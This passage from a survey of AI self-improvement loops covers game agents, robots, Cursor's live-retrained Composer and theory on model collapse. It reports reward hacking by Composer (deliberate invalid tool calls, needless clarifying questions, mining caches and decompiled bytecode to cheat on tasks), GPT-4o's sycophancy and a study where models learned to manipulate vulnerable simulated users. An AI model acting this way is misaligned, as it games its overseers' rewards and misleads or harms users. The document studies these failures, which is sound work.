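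The Gemini model that provided the training reward also produced these scores, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning what that model gives high scores to. The researchers used a separate set of ASKA tests, which detected success from on-screen text, to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor, but they report the gains on the fixed list only in Gemini's scores.

Another experiment gives better evidence because the result is visible in the game. The proposer chose the practice tasks, with instructions to concentrate on skills needed to advance. A person then guided the trained agent through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player has to make. The trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The person chose each step, so the experiment tested whether the agent could follow instructions in the new game, not whether it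 could plan its own progress.

The researchers also used Genie 3, a model that generates a world from a description or an image and updates it as the agent moves. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. The improvement therefore carried over to places where the agent had not practised, although the same scorer judged both sets of tasks.

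Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the cycle as independent of human demonstrations and intervention. This fairly describes the practice itself, but people chose the games, wrote the fixed task list, calibrated the scorer and told the proposer what to emphasise.

It is harder to judge how long the loop could continue. The SIMA 2 paper plots scores over successive rounds but does not state how many rounds there were, how many attempts each contained or which update rule the agent used. It suggests that the agent could keep inventing and learning tasks endlessly, but does not test this. R-Zero's self-written questions deteriorated within five rounds, and the SIMA 2 paper does not track whether its agent's tasks stayed varied and possible.

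The SIMA 2 paper doesn't report whether practice in ASKA made the agent worse at other games. This is a risk because earlier training had already reduced SIMA 2's general ability. Its scores were 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model's in programming, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science. The researchers call these losses modest.

### RoboCat's single round

Google DeepMind had tried a similar loop on robot arms two years earlier. In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) trained one model to control several types of arm. RoboCat receives a picture of the goal, such as an apple in a bowl, instead of a written instruction.

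To teach the model a new task, people recorded 100 to 1,000 demonstrations by remote control. The researchers trained a copy of the model on these, and the copy then practised the task by itself. They added the demonstrations and the practice trajectories to the original data and trained the next general model on all of it.

A robot whose goals are given as pictures can learn from its failures. If the arm misses the bowl and drops the apple beside it, the attempt is still an example of how to put an apple beside a bowl. Software can use the last frame as the goal, a method called hindsight relabelling, so nobody has to grade the attempt.

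RoboCat also trained on attempts paired with a goal picture from a different successful attempt, which required software that could detect success. Crowd workers watched recorded attempts and marked when the robot completed the task. Their marks were used to train a classifier to detect success in new images.

On all four tasks in the comparison, an agent trained with the self-collected data did better than one trained without it. But Bousmalis and colleagues demonstrated only one round, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better RoboCat would collect more useful data the next time. Each new skill also began with human demonstrations.

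### What the physical world adds

A game can reload a saved position, but a robot that has put an apple in a bowl must take it out again before its next attempt. Bousmalis and colleagues point out that resetting the scene can be almost as hard as the original task, so they alternated between tasks that undo each other. When a classifier detected that the robot had inserted an object, the robot could practise removing it. MEDAL++, a 2023 system described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, likewise learns both to perform a task and to undo it, though neither method helps much if the object falls on the floor.

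Robots can also damage themselves or their surroundings. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025), a person was on hand who could end an attempt if a robot got into a bad position. Less obviously, as a gripper wears down or a camera shifts, the same command begins to have a slightly different effect, so older trajectories become a less accurate guide to how the robot behaves now.

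Physical data is also slow to collect. The theorem prover in SGS generated 6.3 million attempts and proofs in its main run. A robot that took 200 seconds to fold a shirt would need about 40 years of nonstop folding to make as many attempts. More robots would shorten that time, but each one needs space, maintenance and someone to deal with accidents.

Finally, the cameras may not show whether an attempt succeeded. In one of Ghasemipour and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but none of its four cameras could see the end of the socket. The simulator tracked the peg's position, so the researchers used that to add a small bonus for success. A real robot would have needed another sensor or a person to check.

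### A reward based on the steps remaining

Ghasemipour and colleagues' main method gets its reward from human demonstrations, so nobody has to score the robot's practice. A model with 3 billion parameters learns to imitate the demonstrations and to predict how many steps remain before the robot reaches its goal. The correct number can be counted from each demonstration, so at step 50 of an 80-step demonstration, 30 steps remain.

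During practice, the reward for an action is

estimated steps remaining before the action − estimated steps remaining after it

If a push lowers the estimate from 40 to 37, the reward is 3. If the robot drops a peg and the estimate rises from 10 to 60, the reward is −50. The software treats an attempt as successful when the estimate falls below a small threshold. A frozen copy of the model makes these estimates, so the reward rule doesn't change as the robot learns.

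The update rule is REINFORCE, but here the reward provides the baseline that was missing from Lin's programming experiments. When software adds up the rewards that follow an action, giving each later one 10% less weight than the one before, the total is approximately

steps remaining at the time of the action − weighted average of later estimates

An action therefore gets a positive score only if the robot comes closer to its goal over roughly the next ten steps.

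The main real-world test used robot arms that push coloured blocks around a table. One person watched three or four robots for about 20 hours over five days. This person replaced fallen blocks and rearranged any table that had gone about five minutes without a reset, but did not tell the robots whether they had succeeded. The robots' success rate rose from about 62–63% to 87–88%. Robots trained on four times as many demonstrations started at about the same level, so practice helped far more than the extra demonstrations.

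The robots then practised pushing a toy banana, which had not appeared in the demonstrations. Two robots improved from about 63% to 85% in around eight hours. A banana tends to spin when pushed off-centre, and the robots learned to push it at the middle or the tips. The estimates were evidently good enough to guide learning with an unfamiliar object.

This ability depended on the model's earlier training on images and text. In simulation, when the reward came from a model trained from random weights, practice helped little unless there were many demonstrations.

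Each round collected just enough data for 16 updates, or about 1,000 recorded steps, so 20 hours contained many rounds. But Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success rates could fall if training continued after they peaked, and they call for better ways to decide when to stop. A policy can still exploit errors in a frozen judge's estimates.

The researchers also had a model write instructions from the camera images, gradually replacing the block-pushing tasks people had chosen. This was the closest any of these robots came to SIMA 2's proposer. Performance seemed to improve on every kind of task, but the operators had set up some tables incorrectly, so the researchers left the results out of their main findings. The project ended in April 2024, before they could repeat the experiment.

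### Practice with human corrections

The robotics company Physical Intelligence kept people much more involved. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert watched the robot and took over by remote control when it made a mistake.

As in Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, a model estimates how many steps remain. Software uses the estimates to decide whether an action turned out better than expected, and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the input for that action. Human corrections always get the positive label. The robot's model trains on actions with either label, but when the robot is working, its input always contains the positive one. The model can therefore learn from poor actions without being prompted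 to repeat them.

Each round restarts from the original pretrained model and uses all the data collected for the task so far. The researchers found that this helped avoid drift. STaR and ReST-EM restarted the same way.

The table compares practice in the two projects. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour.

| Task | Practice | Human help during practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
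| Pushing blocks | 3 or 4 robots for about 20 hours (60–80 robot-hours) | Resets | Success rose from 62–63% to 87–88% |
| Pushing a banana | 2 robots for about 8 hours (16 robot-hours) | Resets | Success rose from 63% to 85% |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, on 4 robots | Resets and labels | Throughput rose by 50%, with success above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 600 autonomous and 360 corrected attempts, on 3 robots | Resets, labels and corrections | Throughput doubled, with about 90% success at folding and labelling |
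| Making espresso | One round of 414 autonomous and 429 corrected attempts | Resets, labels and corrections | Throughput more than doubled, with success above 90% |

Amin and colleagues count attempts instead of practice hours. If every attempt had lasted the full time limit used in the tests, a round of T-shirts and shorts would have taken about 17 robot-hours and a round of boxes about 160. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, but this was a reliability demonstration, not a training run.

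The T-shirt experiment shows that the method can work without corrections. Success passed 90% in the first round, and the second mainly made the robots faster. With boxes, throughput fell after the first round and then doubled after the second, so judging the method on the first round alone would have been misleading.

The paper is inconsistent about how much people helped. Its main text describes 600 of the box attempts in each round as autonomous, while its appendix calls them demonstrations. In a separate test, robots learned to stop folding a shirt with its collar face down and reached 97% success. The main text says this needed no corrections, but the appendix lists more than 650 corrected attempts.

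The two projects checked their robots' work very differently. The block-pushing robots needed only an estimate of whether they were getting closer to a visible goal, while Physical Intelligence's raters judged several aspects of quality that would be hard to capture in a count of remaining steps. Making espresso is much harder than pushing blocks, so the projects don't show which approach is more efficient. Amin and colleagues name labels, corrections and resets as work that future systems should automate.

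### Practising somewhere else

Practising in simulation avoids many of these problems if the skill carries over to real robots. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested transfer from real robots to simulation instead, because it was easier to study. A model that had learned from real robots succeeded in 22% of attempts in a simulator, and a small amount of practice there raised this to 59%. The researchers expect transfer from simulation to real robots to work similarly.

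The more recent *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* describes a model that takes in camera images, reasons in words and chooses the next position of a robot's hand. After retraining on its own successful attempts, it completed 60% of real trials on a two-armed robot that it had never trained on, while the original model completed none. It also showed no measurable loss on nine tests of reasoning, programming and vision, so a model can learn to act without losing the general abilities that SIMA 2 partly lost. The comparison covers only the models before and after retraining, so it doesn't show whether further rounds would help.

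## Composer: a coding agent retrained on its users' reactions

People had to label every practice attempt by Physical Intelligence's robots. A coding assistant with many customers gets rough labels from ordinary use, because customers keep its edits, undo them or complain. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, used these reactions to retrain its own model, Composer, while customers were working with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that this loop could deliver a new version as often as every five hours. The product got slightly better by the company's measures. Composer also learned two ways to escape penalties, and Cursor's staff had to change the reward to stop it.

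### A new version every five hours

A round goes as follows:

1. Customers work with the current checkpoint, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. A training algorithm updates all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
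5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the next round begins.

The new versions go to customers who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Up to 144 five-hour rounds could fit in a 30-day month, but Cursor has not said how many it ran or how often a checkpoint failed the tests.

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving instructions is not. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is simulated. Training on real work avoids both problems.

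### Why the data has to be fresh

Policy-gradient methods use a model's recent behaviour to estimate how to improve it, so each update makes the existing records less useful. Suppose users dislike how often a model writes long comments, and an update cuts them from 30% of replies to 5%. That is about right, since some code needs long comments. Further training on the old records would keep reducing them and might remove the useful ones too. Jackson and colleagues give this risk of overshooting as one reason to train on fresh data. The signal is also noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

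Cursor can get fresh reactions only by giving the new model to customers, so deployment is a step in the training algorithm. A theorem prover, by contrast, can produce fresh attempts at any point in training.

The company had already run a faster loop on Tab, its autocomplete feature, which handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

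0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. Deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and most of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

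### What improved, and by how much

For Composer 1.5, which Cursor released in February 2026, the company compared versions by showing them to different groups of users, a method called A/B testing. Jackson and colleagues report three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Users sending a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

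The company reported these figures itself, without giving margins of error, the number of users or the length of the test. If they are relative changes and, for example, 80% of edits survived before, about 82% survived afterwards. That could matter to a business with many customers, but it is a small gain in ability, if it is one at all. The first two measures are close to what the loop rewards, so they don't show whether Composer got better at other tasks. A single before-and-after comparison also can't show whether progress was continuing or had levelled off.

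Composer's largest reported gain came from methods other than retraining on users' reactions. On CursorBench, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits further pretraining, mostly on code, and reinforcement learning in simulated environments. Composer 2's starting model, Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0%. During the reinforcement learning, pass@k rose along with average performance, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Composer 2 never trained on the same task twice, which may have helped.

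### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. At first, Cursor's software threw out any training example that contained an invalid call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Broken calls could therefore spread without being rewarded. Each failure made an honest attempt less likely and shifted probability to other outputs, including broken calls, which training never penalized.

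The staff fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call now earns −1, so an honest attempt is the better choice again. The report doesn't say how the staff noticed the problem. The filter resembled the gates in earlier loops, except that the model in training could control whether it was triggered.

### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, so a bad edit can lower the reward. A reply with no edit avoids that penalty, and Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky.

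Cursor wants the agent to ask a question when a request is ambiguous. But the reward should penalize the tenth unnecessary question more than the first, and because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never became a disincentive. Without a fix, the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply. Staff saw it falling in their monitoring and changed the reward until the share steadied. They haven't published the old formula or the new one.

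Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing. This works as intended for autocomplete because a programmer loses little when it makes no suggestion, whereas someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed.

Researchers also had to intervene in Composer 2's simulated training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used no tool but the terminal. The researchers watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them.

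### Cheating on self-made tasks

By Composer 2.5, in May 2026, the model was solving most of its training problems, so Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one kind of task that closely resembles the bugs in SSR. An agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to write it again and pass the original tests.

The deletion sometimes left traces. In one task, a Python type-checking tool had stored information about the code in a cache. Composer worked out the cache's format and recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name and inputs). In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode, the form of a program that the computer runs, to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Even if the resulting code was good, the reward taught the model to look for leftovers, which won't exist when a customer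 asks for a new feature. Cursor found both cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents, but does not describe the repairs.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports the effect of adding a judge of task quality and a monitor that tracks how the agent reaches its answer. Across three sets of software problems, the share solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

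Composer 2.5 also used self-distillation, with short hints instead of OEL's notes. A long attempt can include hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward. Software inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and applies the correction only to that step.

Neither this announcement nor the one for Cursor's next model mentions the five-hour loop, so it is unclear how much the loop contributed to either model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) says that training still drew on users' behaviour, since it included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of it from developers working with agents. Engineers specified the reinforcement-learning problems and how to check the solutions, and groups of agents built the environments. SpaceX, whose AI division trained the model with Cursor, has since bought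 the company. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI had already had problems with a model trained partly on users' ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

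OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. This was OpenAI's early assessment, and it did not publish a test that removed only the ratings.

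Before the update's release, automated tests looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

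Users' reactions, which OpenAI monitored along with other signals over the two days after release, also helped reveal the problem. But nothing corrected the model automatically, and people had to decide that the favourable ratings were misleading. Cursor's loop could have produced nine more versions in those two days.

### When approval is a good guide

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users will object if their work isn't done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

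Composer's two hacks only partly support this. A customer who received a broken tool call or a pointless question was probably annoyed, but the reward did not register it. Both hacks exploited the software between the users and the training algorithm. The bug reports were useful because employees read them and rewrote the reward. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, and the rewards that Composer hacked did not capture that.

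User approval should work best as a training signal when users can see the result quickly and need it to be right. For example, a programmer will notice when code crashes, even if the agent explains it politely. *The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful checkers and reports that training on their feedback improved results on five internal coding benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one. But it also concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves.

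Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough for users to notice a crash but not to discover that the code is hard to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor. Warnings became more frequent in 16 of 20 code-quality categories, and new warnings about complex code rose from 7.6 to 22.9 per project per month. Some of that increase may simply reflect more code, and the projects were not using Composer's live-trained versions. Still, people had evidently accepted a good deal of code with such flaws.

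Developers can also misjudge whether an agent has helped them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on real issues in large open-source projects, mostly using Cursor when they had AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the trial is still a reason not to treat users' satisfaction as proof of better work. Measuring the share of edits that users keep doesn't require asking for their impressions, but people also keep code they haven't read closely.

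The link between approval and quality is weaker in conversation, where a pleasant tone can earn approval by itself. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users gave to about one message in a thousand. A separate model learned to predict the hearts, and across ten earlier chatbots its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the real reaction rate. Hearts rose by 9.7% when these scores had a small weight in training, and by 28% when the weight was three times as large. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The chatbot also began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" because users often give a heart when they say goodbye.

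A model can even raise its average approval by harming a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. If 70% of each group approved at first and manipulation raised this to 100% among the vulnerable users, overall approval would rise to 70.6%, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

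Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Users would then judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit, which should make their reactions more informative. But the reactions would be fewer and arrive later, so the loop would have to run more slowly or train on older data.

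## What separates loops that keep improving from loops that stall

The table compares one loop from each of the eight cases. Where later researchers ran the same method for longer, it includes their results.

| Loop | Who sets the tasks | What checks the attempts | Length | Outcome | What people or stronger models supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed programming problems (Lin) | People | Test programs | Ten chained runs of 20 steps | 7B model ended below its starting score | Problems and tests |
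| SGS, theorem proving | People, plus a proposer | Lean | About 200 rounds | Still proving new theorems | 3,323 theorems, filtering by other models, a rubric revised after a test run |
| Absolute Zero, self-written programs | Proposer | Python | Up to 700 steps in a later version | Large early gains; the later version stalled after about step 440 | One program, three task formats, the gate's rules |
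| SSR, software repair | Proposer | Tests that people wrote | 150 steps; five rounds in a later study | Gained 10.4 points; almost flat by round 5 of the later study | Code repositories, tests, detailed instructions |
| R-Zero, mathematics questions | Proposer | Majority vote | Ten rounds in a later study | Peaked in round 3; well below its starting score by round 10 | Instructions for the two roles |
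| OEL, household and crafting tasks | People | No reward; the model's own notes | Three rounds | Below its starting score by round 3 | Simulated surroundings and tasks |
| SIMA 2, 3D games | A Gemini model | Another Gemini model | Not published | Passed people's average score on a fixed list of tasks | Recorded human play, a calibrated scoring prompt |
| Composer, commercial coding | Customers | Customers' reactions | A new version up to every five hours; total not published | Small gains and two reward hacks | Customers' work, staff who repaired the reward |

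SGS kept improving the longest, and it had the most reliable checker. R-Zero and OEL trained on the model's own evaluations of its work, and both ended up performing worse than the untrained model. But the loop on fixed programming problems also collapsed, even though a program checked every answer by running it, so a reliable checker isn't enough to keep a loop improving.

The lengths of these runs are hard to compare. One SGS round contained more than 26,000 attempts at the target theorems, while Lin's whole chain lasted 200 training steps. Researchers also stopped several runs, so nobody knows how much longer their gains would have continued.

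### The gap between answering and judging

Models often recognise a good answer more reliably than they produce one, which is the observation behind sharpening. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain from this difference. They define the generation–verification gap as

gap = accuracy of the answers that the model keeps after judging them − accuracy of all its answers

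Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right. It then judges its own answers, accepting 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 17 points over the original 40%. If training makes the model imitate the kept answers perfectly, it will score 57% in the next round.

Song and colleagues trained four Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, for several rounds on answers to GSM8K's school word problems that each model had generated and judged correct itself. The gap in accuracy between the selected answers and all the model's answers shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. With some verification methods, models with more pretraining had a larger gap relative to their remaining errors, but the larger models didn't keep their gap for longer in this experiment.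 Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, also fell when k was large, possibly because the models misjudged rare correct answers as wrong and training then made those answers less likely.

How much a model gains from judging its own answers depends on the task. On trivia questions, a 72B model was right 41% of the time, and judging its own answers improved its accuracy by less than one point, because recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved only 8.8% at first, and judging added 17 points. The model also has to be able to check the answers. Three smaller models gained almost nothing on the sudoku, although its solutions are easy to check in principle.

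Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, wrote equations for how the gap closes. In a simplified form,

solver's gain per round = a × gap

judge's gain per round = b × gap

where a is larger than b. The table shows what happens if a is 0.5 and b is 0.1.

| Round | Single answer | After judging | Gap | Gain in the next round |
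|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 62.0% | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 56.0% | 63.2% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 59.6% | 63.9% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 61.8% | 64.4% | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Accuracy approaches but never passes 65%. If the judge didn't improve, the limit would be 60%. If the judge improved as fast as the solver, the gap between them would stay at 20 points, and the solver would keep gaining 10 points a round until the judge had no errors left to correct.

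Sun and colleagues found that real training runs followed curves of this shape, but they measured how confident the models were in their answers, not how often the answers were right. They also chose the equations to match the pattern instead of deriving them from how networks learn. They found that a limited number of judgements from a different model helped about equally whether they came early or late in training.

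Lean never accepts a wrong proof, but if the solver never proves a theorem, the loop has no proof of it to train on. Even with a perfect checker, a loop on a fixed list of theorems will therefore stall unless practice on other problems lets the solver prove more of them.

### Training on a model's own output

A loop can also get worse instead of stalling. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied chains of models, each trained on data generated by the previous one. They called the resulting decline model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output narrows until it has little in common with the original data.

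A model retrained on its own solutions can lose a rare method by chance alone. Suppose the method appears in one solution in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 solutions has a 37% chance of containing none that use it, and a model that copies the frequencies in such a sample will never use the method again. Each new round of retraining brings another risk of losing it.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on a collection of text, then had it generate a collection of the same size to train the next model. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When they kept none of the original text in the training data, perplexity worsened from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of it, perplexity worsened only slightly.

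Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing the old data. They trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. When they replaced the earlier stories with each model's own, errors on test stories increased with each model. When they instead added each model's stories to the original ones and all those generated since, errors stayed level or fell.

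They also proved a version of this for linear models. If each round replaces the data, it adds about one unit of error, so 100 rounds add 100 units. If the data accumulate, round i adds about 1/i² units, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. This limit depends on keeping the original data. If each round generates a larger dataset but discards the original, the error grows more slowly than 100 units per 100 rounds but without limit, reaching about 5.2 units after 100 rounds.

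A limit on the error doesn't mean the model improves. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone. These experiments also used whatever the models generated, whereas most self-improving agents select their training data.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how filtering synthetic data affects repeated retraining. In its mathematical model, the checker's estimate of the truth is slightly wrong, and it accepts any data close enough to that estimate. Suppose a line has a true slope of 2.0, the checker's estimate is 2.1, and a model trained on a little real data estimates 2.6. Repeated filtering and retraining moves the model's estimate to 2.1, which cuts its error from 0.6 to 0.1. But if the model starts at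 2.05, it also moves to 2.1, and its error doubles. A stricter checker changes how fast the estimate moves, but it still ends at 2.1.

Early gains can be large when the checker has much more information than the model. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, filtered by a checker. Its digits then looked comparable to those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images, while a version retrained on unfiltered output deteriorated badly.

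The proof covers only linear regression, but it suggests that SIMA 2, for instance, would come to play in whatever way the Gemini scorer rates highly, even when those ratings are wrong. R-Zero has no fixed judge to converge on, because the latest solver produces each round's labels.

### Rounds that bring nothing new

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, looked for a warning that would appear before accuracy fell. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how hard the next round's text is for it to predict:

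learnable information gain = difficulty of predicting the new round's text − difficulty of predicting the previous round's text

A positive gain means the new round contains patterns the small model hasn't learned. Wang and colleagues tracked the gain over 15 rounds of R-Zero on a 4B model. The table gives results on 500 mathematics problems, with eight solutions sampled for each.

| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
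|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (gain reaches zero) | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 (accuracy peaks) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

According to the paper, the decline began in round 9, but its figures already show a loss of almost five points by round 8. By the end, the model was less reliable and solved fewer problems within eight attempts. This is worse than the trade-off in Yue and colleagues' experiments, where the single-attempt success rate kept rising.

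Wang and colleagues tested six methods, and in all of them accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. The gain looks useful for deciding when to stop. It fell below their warning threshold one to four rounds before each peak, and stopping after two consecutive rounds below the threshold raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. That is less than a point below the result of using test scores to choose the best checkpoint.

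It is less convincing as a measure of how much a model can still learn. In theory, the gain equals the difference between the two rounds' data plus the change in their variety, and these can cancel out. Suppose the previous round was half algebra and half geometry, so the small model assigns equal probability to each. If the new round is 90% algebra, the difference contributes +0.37 and the loss of variety −0.37, so the gain is zero even though the curriculum has changed a lot. We can't tell from that zero whether the change was useful. Strange text can also score highly because it's hard to predict, so the long "or" statements from the unguided SGS proposer might have scored well.

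Wang and colleagues also added outside problems once the gain had run out, choosing ones that resembled the model's failures and differed from what it had already practised. The average mathematics score rose by another 2.1 points, so the model could still learn after its own data had stopped helping.

### Four conditions

These theories and experiments suggest four conditions for lasting improvement: a checker outside the model, new material from outside, tasks that stay valid and varied, and updates that preserve earlier skills. The eight cases give each condition some support, but each condition has exceptions.

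One experiment that supports using an outside checker involved no retraining. In the Mirror Loop study, described in a survey by Chen and colleagues, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount that changed in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single verification step in the third round led them to make larger changes again. Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops deteriorate, but that nobody has established the minimum amount of outside checking needed.

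J-Zero doesn't fit this condition well. Its judge is part of the loop, yet the solver improved for ten rounds, including on open-ended tasks. This may be because the judge brought in outside information from its earlier training, or because its new labels didn't depend on its own scores.

The results also fit the solver–judge equations, since the version with a frozen judge soon levelled off. When Chu and colleagues removed the comparisons between answers built up from parts and answers written in one attempt, the final average fell by 1.6 points. Those comparisons give the judge answers that should be better than the solver's usual work, which may keep the gap between solver and judge open for longer.

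*G-Zero* is a more extreme test because it has no judge. Huang and colleagues concluded that its results prove a model can improve from internal feedback alone. But it peaked early, which suggests that internal feedback can start a loop more easily than sustain one.

The SGS run didn't need new outside material. It used the same list of theorems for 200 rounds, and the list was hard enough that roughly a third were still unproved at the end. Extra starting tasks did little for the plateaus of SWE-Growth and Absolute Zero. Wang and colleagues' problems were probably more useful because they targeted what the model was getting wrong. In their comparison, choosing problems this way beat adding them at random, whatever the number added.

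Valid and varied tasks were essential in some loops, including the Python runs that collapsed without a gate and R-Quest, which depended on screening its questions. But SGS gained nothing from valid theorems unrelated to its targets, so tasks also have to develop skills the model will need.

The loss of earlier skills best explains why some loops failed even with good checkers. Lin's models got worse while practising valid problems with a reliable test, and OEL's models became worse at using their notes. Guarding against this loss isn't enough to keep a loop improving, since STaR restarted from the original model every time and still slowed down.

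Good tasks and careful updates seem to determine whether a loop collapses, while the checker and the available material have more influence on how far it can improve. This conclusion is tentative because the cases differ in model size, subject and length, and no study here varied all four conditions in the same loop.

### Superhuman Go programs with a hidden weakness

Self-play in Go comes closer to meeting these conditions than any of the language-model loops, but the superhuman programs trained this way still had a weakness that their ratings didn't show.

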